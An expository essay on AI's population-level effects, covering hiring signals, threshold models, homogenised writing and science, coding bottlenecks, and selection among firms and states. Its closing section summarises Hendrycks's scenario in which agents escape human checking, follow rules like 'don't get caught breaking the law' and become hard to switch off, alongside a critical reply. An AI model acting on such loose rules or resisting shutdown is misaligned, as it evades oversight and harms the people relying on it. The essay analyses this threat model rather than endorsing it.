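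A better cover letter does not always help even the applicant who sends it. In two field experiments by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, described in *Labor Market Signals*, language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the applicants did not receive more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in the standard passages, which recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Recruiters on Freelancer.com could not have done this reliably, since they had no way of knowing which letters were written without a language model.

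The applicants in these experiments used the free ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, according to the SUFE university newsletter *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, so Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, expects newer tools to have larger effects. If a newer tool also improved the passages that recruiters read closely, its first users might well get more interviews, and recruiters would then have less reason to trust those passages.

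### A simulated market without proposals

Nobody measured the ability of workers on Freelancer.com, so Galdin and Silbert used a model, fitted to data from before ChatGPT, to estimate whether able workers lost jobs to weaker ones. In the model, each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal, and able workers find effort easier. Employers see the price, the proposal and some facts about the worker, such as country and reputation, and hire whoever seems the best value, or nobody. Galdin and Silbert estimated each worker's ability from the worker's price and effort.

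Employers would pay an estimated $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. The correlation between proposal scores and ability was 0.55, whereas the other facts employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

Galdin and Silbert then removed proposals from the model, leaving workers to compete on price and those other facts. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they could not always match the lowest bids. Wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off even though they no longer spent time on proposals. Employers were very slightly better off, because lower prices more than made up for weaker hires. The total benefit to workers and employers fell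 by 1%.

These results come from comparing two versions of a model and probably overstate what has happened so far. Proposals are worthless in the simulation, but in 2024 employers were still responding to good ones. The model also gives employers no new way to test applicants.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages in the months after the launch, or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. They suggest that employers made up for the signal's lost value by relying on work histories. But hiring is also nearly steady in the simulation, where the overall rate falls by only 1.5% while the jobs go to different people. The unchanged wages are harder to reconcile with the simulation. In Galdin and Silbert's data, which cover a longer period, the average winning bid did fall, from $113 to $108, but by then twice as many applicants were competing for each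 job.

### More applications than anyone can read

The number of applications is a separate problem from their quality. Galdin and Silbert counted an average of 29 applications per job before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Judging by their clicks, employers seriously considered about 12 of the 29 and 17 of the 63, which is a smaller share. Each application was also less than half as likely to win the job.

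We cannot tell how much of the increase in applications AI caused. The number of workers applying rose from about 92,000 to 134,000, while the average number of applications per worker rose from 10 to 13. Freelancer.com limits how many applications a worker can send, from 6 a month on a free account to 100 on the Plus plan, and Cui and colleagues think these limits may explain why they saw no large jump in applications after the tool's launch. A limit also gives workers a reason to be selective again, because each application to an unsuitable job leaves one fewer for other jobs.

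Employers who advertise on sites without such limits may be more exposed. In 2025, LinkedIn reported that job applications had risen by 45% in a year. Cui and colleagues, citing a New York Times article headlined "Employers Are Buried in A.I.-Generated Résumés", note that many people believe generative AI is a main cause. This is a belief rather than a measured effect, and a weak job market would also increase applications.

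Overload can do harm even when the tool that causes it helps people produce more good submissions. Suppose a software company's security team can check 40 flaw reports a week. It receives 30, of which 10 are real, and finds all 10. Then a text generator increases the number of reports to 120, of which 15 are real. If the team cannot tell the reports apart without checking them, it checks 40 at random and finds 5 real flaws on average. People report more real flaws than before, but the company fixes half as many. Each extra report takes its sender almost no effort, but it reduces the chance that the team will check someone else's.

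A refundable deposit could help here. If the company charged $50 and returned it for every real flaw, a sender with a 90% chance of being right would expect to lose $5, and one with a 5% chance would expect to lose $47.50. The careless sender would again pay far more than the careful one, which is Spence's condition. Deposits are less suitable for a court or a welfare office, where a claimant with a good case may not have the money.

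### What employers use instead

On Freelancer.com, employers began to rely more on workers' records. After the launch, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger, though the link with final job offers did not change significantly. A record of completed jobs is much harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, so employers began to give records more weight just as more applications came from people without one. Cui and colleagues warn that the effect could be worse for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who often have little besides their written applications to be judged on.

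Other replacements test the applicant directly. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests for more valuable jobs, and short contracts in which the worker does the first 10% of a job before the employer commits to the rest. These take the employer's time as well as the applicant's, so an employer with 63 applicants can offer them to only a few and still has to choose those few, probably from their written applications and records.

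Vaccari's model includes such tests as supervised work trials, in which able applicants have a larger advantage over weaker ones than they do in writing. In the earlier example, suppose a trial takes a weaker applicant two hours and an able one half an hour, which is enough to separate them without a letter. If the employer can supervise only half the trial, writing has to provide the other half of the deterrent. With the tool that narrows the gap, an able applicant then spends 15 minutes on the trial and 45 minutes on writing. The total is one hour, compared with an hour and a half if the employer relied on text alone.

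In the model, more testing can leave employers knowing less about applicants, because the company that sells the writing tool may redesign it in response. When employers can test very little, the seller may earn most from able applicants, who need a lot of text to stand out. As testing increases, able applicants need less text, and the seller may earn more by helping weaker applicants blend in. The problem disappears once testing is thorough enough to deter weaker applicants by itself. Vaccari has no data on how often real sellers behave this way.

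### Worse, or merely different

Losing a signal can be an improvement if the signal was expensive or misleading. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that applicants' access to AI can reduce an evaluator's mistakes as well as increase them. Mistakes might fall, for example, if an excellent programmer who writes poor English had been losing jobs to a fluent but mediocre one. There was probably less room for such an improvement on Freelancer.com, because employers there had not been paying extra for general writing quality.

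The other possible benefit is the saving in effort. In Vaccari's model, AI makes society better off if the resources it saves in producing signals exceed the cost of developing the tool and any loss from judging people less accurately. In the example of the two-hour letter, the average applicant spent half an hour on letters before the tool and 12 minutes afterwards. Leaving aside the cost of building it, the tool is an improvement if the loss from hiring blindly is worth less than the 18 minutes saved per applicant. Applicants' gains from looking able don't count, because a better chance for one applicant means a worse chance for others.

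Applicants on Freelancer.com may not even have saved time. The average time per application fell from about 1.5 minutes to 1.1, but the number of applications per job more than doubled, so applicants together spent roughly 68 minutes on each job instead of 43, and employers had more to read. If AI caused much of the increase in applications, the change has left able workers and newcomers worse off, while employers have lost less because they pay lower prices.

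## Thresholds, imitation and bottlenecks

Multiplying the writing tool's benefit to one job applicant by the number of applicants would overstate its total benefit, because part of each applicant's gain came at the expense of the others. Estimates made this way can be wrong by much more, and in either direction. They can be far too low when people act only after enough others have acted, because a small change in one person can then set off a change in everybody. If work has to pass through several stages, the estimate can be far too high, because a large improvement at one stage can have almost no effect on the final output.

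### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions that become more or less worthwhile depending on how many other people make them. His main example is a riot. The police are less likely to catch a rioter in a large crowd than in a small one, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before it is worthwhile for them to do so. Granovetter thought the same model could describe strikes, the spread of birth control in Korean villages and people walking out of a boring lecture. The firms that would test their products only if they were confident enough that a rival would do the same also had a kind of threshold, though each was watching a single rival.

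Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

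A technology that makes joining easier lowers people's thresholds, but the size of the average reduction is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose an app that shows where the police are lowers the thresholds of the 50 most reluctant people in the second crowd by 30 each. The average threshold falls by 15, but there is still only one rioter, because nobody has a threshold of 1. If the app instead lowers every threshold above 0 by 1, the average falls by only about 1, but two people now have a threshold of 1. They follow the first rioter, and the chain continues until all 100 have joined. A researcher who asked people in the crowd how much easier the app made it to join would expect the first version to have the larger effect, although only the second starts a riot.

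Granovetter's model gives an exact rule for the last arrow in Coleman's diagram, from individual action to population outcome. Let F(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If a share *r* has joined, a share F(*r*) will have joined at the next step, and the crowd settles where F(*r*) = *r*. At that point everyone whose threshold has been met is rioting and nobody else is, so no one has a reason to change.

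Sudden jumps also occur in less contrived crowds. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, then widened the curve while keeping the average fixed. As the standard deviation rose towards 12.2, the number of rioters gradually increased to about six. Just beyond 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. A wider curve gives more people low thresholds, and at that point there are just enough of them for the riot to spread beyond the first six or so.

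Who happens to turn up also matters. Suppose that thresholds in a city range evenly from 0% to 99%, and that crowds of 100 form at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody is willing to start. In another 14%, one person starts but nobody has the 1% threshold needed to join next. About half of all crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, and two cities with identical populations could have very different histories of rioting.

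### Large groups and small ones

Granovetter did not test the model against data, and it is hard to know a person's threshold before they act. The model also unrealistically assumes that someone with a threshold of 20 never joins when 19 others have joined and always joins when 20 have. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people make mistakes, so the probability of joining rises smoothly as the crowd approaches and passes a person's threshold. In their main simulations, the average error rate was about 3%.

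They applied this to Granovetter's critical case, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, in 100 simulated crowds of 100 people. With exact thresholds, only about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation. With occasional mistakes, participation rose to about 100% across the crowds within 25 steps, because somebody eventually joined slightly too early and filled the gap where the chain would have stopped. Crowds of 1,000 needed only about 10 steps. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before, because chance leaves wider gaps between thresholds in a small group and there are fewer people who might join early by mistake.

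These simulations limit Granovetter's lesson. In a large population whose members are fairly willing to act, the exact distribution of thresholds matters less than in the square, and average willingness is a better guide. In a small group, such as the handful of states or AI companies in a race, one missing participant can still decide the outcome. Mistakes can also start a movement that would not have begun if everyone had followed their thresholds exactly, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

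The basic model also assumes that everyone can see the whole crowd. When Granovetter gave friends more weight than strangers, the evenly spread thresholds that had brought in all 100 people most often produced a single rioter, because people were responding to different parts of the crowd. A technology that changes who sees whom, as the feeds did in the example of group polarisation, can therefore matter as much as one that makes the act easier. There is some experimental evidence that early movers matter. Macy and Evtushenko cite a 2006 study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, which showed that the chance choices of the first people can decide which cultural products become hits.

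### Mild preferences and sharp patterns

Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it to describe people leaving a neighbourhood. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, wrote 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line to represent two groups of people. Each person wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to belong to their own group, and anyone dissatisfied moved to the nearest place that met this demand. At first 26 people were dissatisfied. Their moves made some others dissatisfied, who then moved too, and after two rounds everyone was satisfied.

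By then the line had sorted itself into six blocks averaging 12 people, and about 81% of people's neighbours belonged to their own group, though nobody had asked for more than half. A line of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, but people who move one at a time have no way of arranging it. On a board of 208 squares, the share of like neighbours similarly rose from about half to about four-fifths.

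The pattern is more segregated than individual preferences would suggest because each move affects others in ways the mover doesn't consider. When a star leaves a mixed stretch of the line, the remaining stars there become more outnumbered, and some of them now want to leave too. When it arrives somewhere else, the zeros there become more outnumbered.

Schelling found a case in which making it harder to move improved the outcome. When a group is only 10% or 20% of the population and its members each want at least four of their eight neighbours to be from the group, few places qualify, so they all travel to the same few. Schelling limited how far people could move, and let those who found nothing suitable within range settle for the nearest place with three like neighbours. Such places are more common, and as other people arrived, each person who had settled gained a fourth. Everyone got the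 neighbourhood they wanted and travelled less. An analyst who looked only at how the limit restricted each person would have judged it harmful.

These results do not show why American cities are segregated. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation as Americans practised it. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, without claiming that either mattered less than individual choice. The model's result also depends on how sharply people react. According to Macy and Evtushenko, Bruch and Mare showed in 2006 that the segregated pattern becomes unstable if people respond gradually to a neighbourhood's composition rather than leaving at a fixed point.

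So an observer cannot infer residents' preferences from a city's segregation, because mild preferences, strong preferences and organised exclusion can all produce the same pattern. An arms race also doesn't show what the governments in it wanted.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Rioters and movers respond to other people's behaviour, but people who all use the same tool can also become more alike without seeing what the others do. In an early experiment on this, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then each rated six of the stories without knowing that some writers had had help.

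Readers rated the stories of writers who could ask for five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for the audience and for development into a book). With one idea, the increases were 5.4% and 3.7%. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored lowest on an earlier creativity test. Access to five ideas made their stories up to 26.6% better written in the readers' judgment, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. The writing tool on Freelancer.com also gave the most help to people whose letters had been weakest.

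Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using a language model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. They measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. Stories by writers who could get one AI idea were closer than unaided stories, by 10.7% of the range among unaided stories. For writers who could get five ideas, the difference was 8.9%. The stories of writers who could use AI were also about 5% closer to the ideas that GPT-4 had proposed, which suggests that writers stayed near their starting point. Readers rated each story's novelty separately, so a story could seem new to someone who read six stories even if it resembled many that they never saw.

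*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports a similar pattern in another story-writing experiment, where individual stories mixed more genres but the collection drifted towards genres that were already popular. Writers tended to mix more genres when the AI did more of the creative work, averaging 4.07 per story when they mainly approved what the AI produced and 3.45 when they wrote without it. The stories also shifted towards fantasy, crime and science fiction, and relied less on personal experience. The researchers think the genre shift probably reflects how common those genres are in AI training data. The genre labels came from a language model, though a second model from another developer broadly confirmed the pattern.

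Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which writers are better off individually but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. Their experiment supports both claims, but it does not show a dilemma in the game-theoretic sense, which would require one writer's use of AI to lower others' payoffs, for instance because readers tired of similar stories. The writers had no financial incentive to do well and did not compete for an audience, and no reader saw enough stories to tire of them. If readers did tire of similar stories, a writer with an unusual voice might earn more as everyone else became alike, which would partly reverse the narrowing.

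### Scientists and their topics

The largest study of this kind, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its answers against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, so the typical AI tool in the study is an image classifier or a statistical learning method, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of generative AI preliminary.

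Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The gaps in output and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that AI merely attracted people who were already successful. AI users may still have differed from other scientists in ways that early publications don't reflect, such as ambition or access to money.

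Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on related subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was also smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. AI papers were more concentrated on a few central problems, and Hao and colleagues report that scientists engaged 22% less with one another's work. They infer that AI draws research towards areas that already have plenty of data.

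This is good evidence that research using AI is more concentrated than other research. It is weaker evidence that science as a whole has narrowed, because it compares two sets of papers and the AI set is less than 1% of the total. Papers that share any method will probably resemble one another more than papers that do not. AI has reduced the range of science if its users would otherwise have spread across many topics, but not if the AI papers are additional to what would have been published anyway.

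A later study, *Does artificial intelligence advance science? (2026)*, is more favourable but does not contradict them. It links the use of AI to papers that combine ideas in more novel ways, introduce more novel objects of study and attract more citations, though the results depend heavily on how researchers use AI. It measures individual papers, not the breadth of a field. As with the stories, each paper could be unusual by past standards while many of them were unusual in the same way.

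An invented example shows how much a field could lose even when every researcher gains. Ten laboratories are looking for the cause of a disease among ten candidates, exactly one of which is right. Each laboratory investigates a different candidate, so one of them is certain to succeed. Then an AI tool gives one candidate a 19% chance of being right and each of the others a 9% chance. A laboratory that wants the best chance of being right now chooses the favoured candidate, which raises its chance from 10% to 19%. If all ten do this, the chance that anybody finds the cause falls from 100% to 19%.

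Whether all the laboratories would work on the favoured candidate depends on how they receive credit. Suppose those that reach the right answer share the credit equally. A third laboratory on the favourite would then expect only a third of 19%, or about 6%, less than the 9% it would expect from a candidate of its own. Two laboratories therefore work on the favourite, the other eight each take a different candidate, and the chance that somebody finds the cause is 91%. The tool is the same in both versions, but the loss is far smaller when each laboratory on a crowded topic receives less credit.

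Some of Hao and colleagues' findings suggest that crowding into popular topics has not yet hurt scientists. AI papers receive on average 98.7% more citations a year than other papers, so a researcher who joins the popular topics does well, at least while AI papers are rare. The same caution applies to careers. Junior scientists who use AI advance faster, but teams that use it have 31% fewer junior scientists on average (1.99 compared with 2.89). If every team changed in this way and the number of teams stayed the same, there would be fewer junior positions, and comparing the scientists who hold them would not reveal the loss.

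### What a cheaper task is worth

Economists who estimate what AI will do for a whole economy often start from a rule that leaves out imitation altogether and adds up savings. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an economy where prices reflect costs, a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that activity's weight in the economy. Applied to tasks, the rule is:

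gain ≈ share of total cost × proportional cost saving

If a tool halves the cost of tasks that make up a fifth of all costs, it saves 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or a tenth of the total. Even if it did those tasks for free, it would save only a fifth. This is why very large improvements on one task can leave national statistics almost unchanged.

The best-known application to AI is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that over ten years AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy's tasks and cut their cost by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% rise over the decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because AI tools have improved greatly since. If they affected twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the same formula would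 give about 2.6%.

The formula has two limits that more recent inputs would not remove. It assumes that prices reflect all costs and benefits, so it would include the time applicants save on cover letters but miss what employers lose when letters stop being informative. It is also accurate only for small changes. When one task becomes much cheaper but still needs other tasks alongside it, its share of total cost shrinks, and each further saving is worth less than the last.

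### Writing code and releasing it

Software is a good place to look for this effect because programmers leave a public record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, the main website for sharing and managing code, and combined the public record with Microsoft's internal data on who used which tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a task alone.

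They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Matching within the same week would have been unreliable, since many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. But anything else that changed during the year could affect the result. As a check, they ran the same test on coding tools that do not use AI.

Work on GitHub goes through a sequence of stages. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the project. A repository holds one project, and a release is a packaged version for people to use. The table shows a developer's activity after adopting all three generations of tools, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

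| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Within single generations of tools, the gains also shrank between writing code and releasing it. Autocomplete, for example, raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

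Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work that AI has not speeded up as much, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing a launch. They summarise this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At 0, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1, each input's share of total cost stays the same when its price changes. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage requires.

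To see what such a low number implies, take one stage with an elasticity of 0.25 that gives code and human work equal weight:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Human work, code and output all start at 1. If human work stays fixed and code increases by 1%, output rises by 0.5%, as Hulten's rule predicts. If code doubles, output rises by only 21%, not the 50% the rule predicts. If code increases tenfold, output rises by about 26%, which is roughly its ceiling however much code is added. The equal weights are invented, and in practice developers could spend the time they save on reviewing. But output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1 and human work stays fixed.

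Some of the measured decline may have other causes. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since an agent can write many more of them than the job needs. Each release may also contain more than it used to, so the number of releases may understate the gain. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can judge quality only indirectly, and that their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. A randomised trial they cite, by Becker and colleagues, found that such tools made experienced developers 19% slower, while other studies found gains of 35% to 40%.

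A pull request takes up a reviewer's time as well as its author's. If developers submit two and a half times as many and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers must divide their attention among more requests, as the security team had to with the extra flaw reports. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth makes a related complaint about science, borrowing a comparison with a motorway where a tollbooth causes the delay, so adding lanes does not help.

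Releases measure developers' output, but what matters to everyone else is whether people use the software. Demirer and colleagues examined new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a download site. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, more mildly at Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and the share that fail to find even a modest audience has grown.

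The reason may be partly that the additional apps are poor and partly that users take time to discover good ones. Demirer and colleagues cannot yet tell how much each contributes, but they cite a study of books that provides some support for the first explanation. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

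Demirer and colleagues expect the gains to depend on whether AI takes over more of the later stages, for example by writing code that needs less review. If it does, releases could rise much faster than they have so far. The next limit would be the time people have to try new apps, and a developer who gained more of it would mostly take it from other developers.

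## Selection among firms and states

The developers, rioters and job applicants in the earlier examples all responded to other people or to a new tool. A technology can also change a population even if nobody in it changes their behaviour. Suppose a few haulage companies plan their routes with software, the rest use paper maps, and no company ever switches. If the software saves fuel, the companies that use it can buy more lorries each year than the others. Eventually software plans most journeys, because the companies that always used it now own most of the lorries.

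This is selection, meaning change in a population because some variants survive, grow or attract imitators more than others. It can produce the fifth link, in which a new pattern lasts or spreads, without anyone calculating what is advantageous.

### Three conditions and an equation

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection in 1970, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine*. Individuals must differ in form or behaviour, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these traits. The conditions apply to more than genes. The haulage companies, for example, differ in how they plan routes, the differences affect how fast they grow, and each company plans its routes much as it did the year before.

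Biologists describe the result with the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here *x* is the share of the population that has a trait, *f* is the growth rate of those who have it, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. A trait spreads if its owners grow faster than average. Because the right-hand side includes *x*, a trait spreads slowly while it is rare.

When growth comes in yearly steps, the equivalent rule is that the new share equals the old share × (1 + own growth) / (1 + average growth). Suppose companies with the software own 1% of all lorries and add 20% to their fleets each year, while the others add 10%. In the first year, their share rises only from 1% to 1.09%. The ratio of their lorries to the others' is multiplied by 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, each year, and it must rise 99-fold for them to own half of all lorries, which takes about 53 years. If they doubled their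 fleets each year instead, the factor would be 1.82 and they would own half after about 8 years.

After those 53 years, the companies with paper maps have more than 150 times as many lorries as they started with. None of them had to fail, and an owner who looked only at the company's accounts would see no reason to change.

The equation contains only growth rates. If the software saved fuel by sending lorries through quiet villages at night, it would spread just as fast, because the villagers' lost sleep does not slow any company's growth. Selection can therefore spread a practice that does great harm to outsiders, even if no manager intends the harm or knows about it.

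### Firms that never worked out the best choice

The economist Armen Alchian applied this reasoning to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that managers cannot maximise profits because they do not know what the results of their decisions will be. But firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An economist who knew where the stations were could predict which road the travellers still moving would be on, even though the travellers had not known where the stations were.

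Predictions of this kind are about the population rather than its individual members. Alchian reasoned that if wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour will do better than the rest, so the industry will come to use less labour even if no manager thought about wages. A firm also only has to be better than its actual rivals, not the best it could be.

Alchian's argument works only if firms that succeed go on doing what made them succeed. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, attributes this persistence to routines, the settled ways in which a firm hires, produces and sets prices. In their models, a firm that earns enough keeps its routines and uses its profits to expand, while a firm that earns too little looks for better techniques or copies a rival's. Their simulated economy produced growth in output and wages broadly like that of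 the United States in the first half of the twentieth century, although none of its firms maximised anything. Matching a few smooth national totals is a weak test, however, because conventional growth models match them too.

Selection often leads to the same result as calculation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between firms that test their products and firms that rush them, a firm that rushes earns more whatever its rivals do. If firms invest what they earn, those that rush will grow faster, and rushing will take over even if no manager compares the payoffs.

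In the assurance game, the result of selection depends on the share of firms that test at the start. If each firm meets rivals at random, testers earn more on average only when they are over half of all firms. This threshold matches the 50% confidence a calculating firm needed that its rival would test.

### States, technology and scale

Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to governments in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority above states protects them, so a state that looks after itself badly is likely to suffer. Waltz did not assume that governments are rational, but he expected that states would copy successful rivals or fall behind, so rivals would come to resemble one another, particularly in how they organised their armies.

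In 2015 Allan Dafoe used military and economic competition to explain the direction of technology, in a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. He was responding to a dispute among scholars of technology. Determinists held that technology develops along its own path and shapes society. Social constructivists replied that people with particular interests and ideas shape technology, and that early bicycle designs, for example, could have led to a different design from the modern one.

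Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, explained his theory on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025. He agrees with critics of determinism that technology merely opens a door, but adds that military and economic competition "forces us through". When a new technology appears, most groups could ignore it. But if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

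In his account, selection works at several levels. People can make something to suit their taste, and a culture can value it. To spread widely, it has to compete with other uses for resources, and the society that supports it has to withstand its neighbours. Finally, the natural environment has to be able to sustain that society. A community's choice can last a long time at the lower levels before competition at a higher level ends it.

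Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government gathered gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says that the Japanese forgot the technology, which is too strong, since villagers went on using old matchlocks to protect their crops. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return the next year with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had given Japan time that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had.

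The Japanese case is good evidence that outside pressure can end a society's freedom to refuse a technology. It is weaker evidence of selection, because Japan survived and its leaders deliberately changed course after seeing what they faced. Dafoe also chose it because the pressure is unusually easy to distinguish from what people wanted. In most cases, people have absorbed the pressure so thoroughly that it is hard to separate from their own wishes.

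Dafoe's other example, a peaceful one, is Britain's electricity supply. According to the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain kept many small local power companies, partly because they suited its tradition of local government, until war made the cost too high. In the interview, Dafoe dated the change to the Second World War, but Parliament authorised a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had exposed the problem.

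Dafoe also proposed that determinists and constructivists could both be right, because they study different scales. He noticed that scholars who use close-up methods, such as ethnography, tend to conclude that individual decisions matter, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that no individual controls. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some show that wind makes ripples, others show that stones make splashes, and a third group reports that the water rises and falls with the position of the moon. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss the third group's finding just because they have never seen the moon touch the water.

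With the same growth rates throughout, software plans the routes of 2.4% of the haulage companies' lorries after ten years and 98% after a hundred. A historian who interviewed the owners in the first decade would be right that family habits, stubbornness and a preference for maps explain how almost every company operates. An economist who looked only at the whole century would also be mostly right to conclude that the industry was bound to adopt the software.

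This reconciliation holds only if the advantage lasts the whole century. If a minister banned the software in the twentieth year, one person's decision would determine the long-run result, and only the close-up historian would have noticed the minister. Dafoe acknowledges that individuals can matter in this way. He told 80,000 Hours that in crises a lot depends on the ideas and character of the people present, and gave this as one reason he joined DeepMind.

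### AI systems as the population

In the examples so far, technology gives some competing firms and states an advantage. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, treated the AI systems themselves as the population. He argued that they will meet Lewontin's conditions because different users will want different systems, developers will base new systems on old ones, and people will copy the more successful ones more often. He then argued that evolution usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that, intentionally or not, helps something spread at the expense of others. Software that takes over a clerk's job is selfish in this sense.

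In Hendrycks's scenario, companies give AI agents more and more work because they cost less than staff. Managers stop checking the results after months without a mistake, and companies that insist on checking lose customers to those that don't. Some companies also give their agents weaker rules, such as "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". Hendrycks expects these agents to do better, because they can do everything the strict agents can and more. Managers are also more likely to keep an agent that has become inconvenient to switch off. Over many rounds of copying, people end up relying on systems that nobody would have chosen at the start.

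The claim about weaker rules is doubtful because the advantage of extra options depends on how other people react to them. Suppose companies whose agents follow strict rules grow 10% a year and companies whose agents follow loose rules grow 15%, except that a loose company loses 40% of its business in any year when inspectors catch it. If inspectors catch 5% of the loose companies each year, those companies together grow by 12.7% and take over. If inspectors catch 20%, they grow by only 5.8% and the strict companies win. The loose agents have the same extra options in both cases, but selection favors the companies using them only if inspectors catch fewer than about 11% of those companies each year.

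In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they note that breeding spaniels does too, and spaniels are not selfish. Selfishness is common in wild animals because nobody chooses which of them reproduce, whereas breeders have commonly killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks shows selection will occur in the broad sense that includes breeding, but then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection.

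Boudry and Friederich also give other reasons to doubt that AI development closely resembles evolution. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a system's ancestry is mixed, and they may replace a whole design at once instead of changing it in small steps. They also have some idea of what a change will do before they try it. For these reasons, Boudry and Friederich place AI far from the clearest cases of natural selection, though not outside it.

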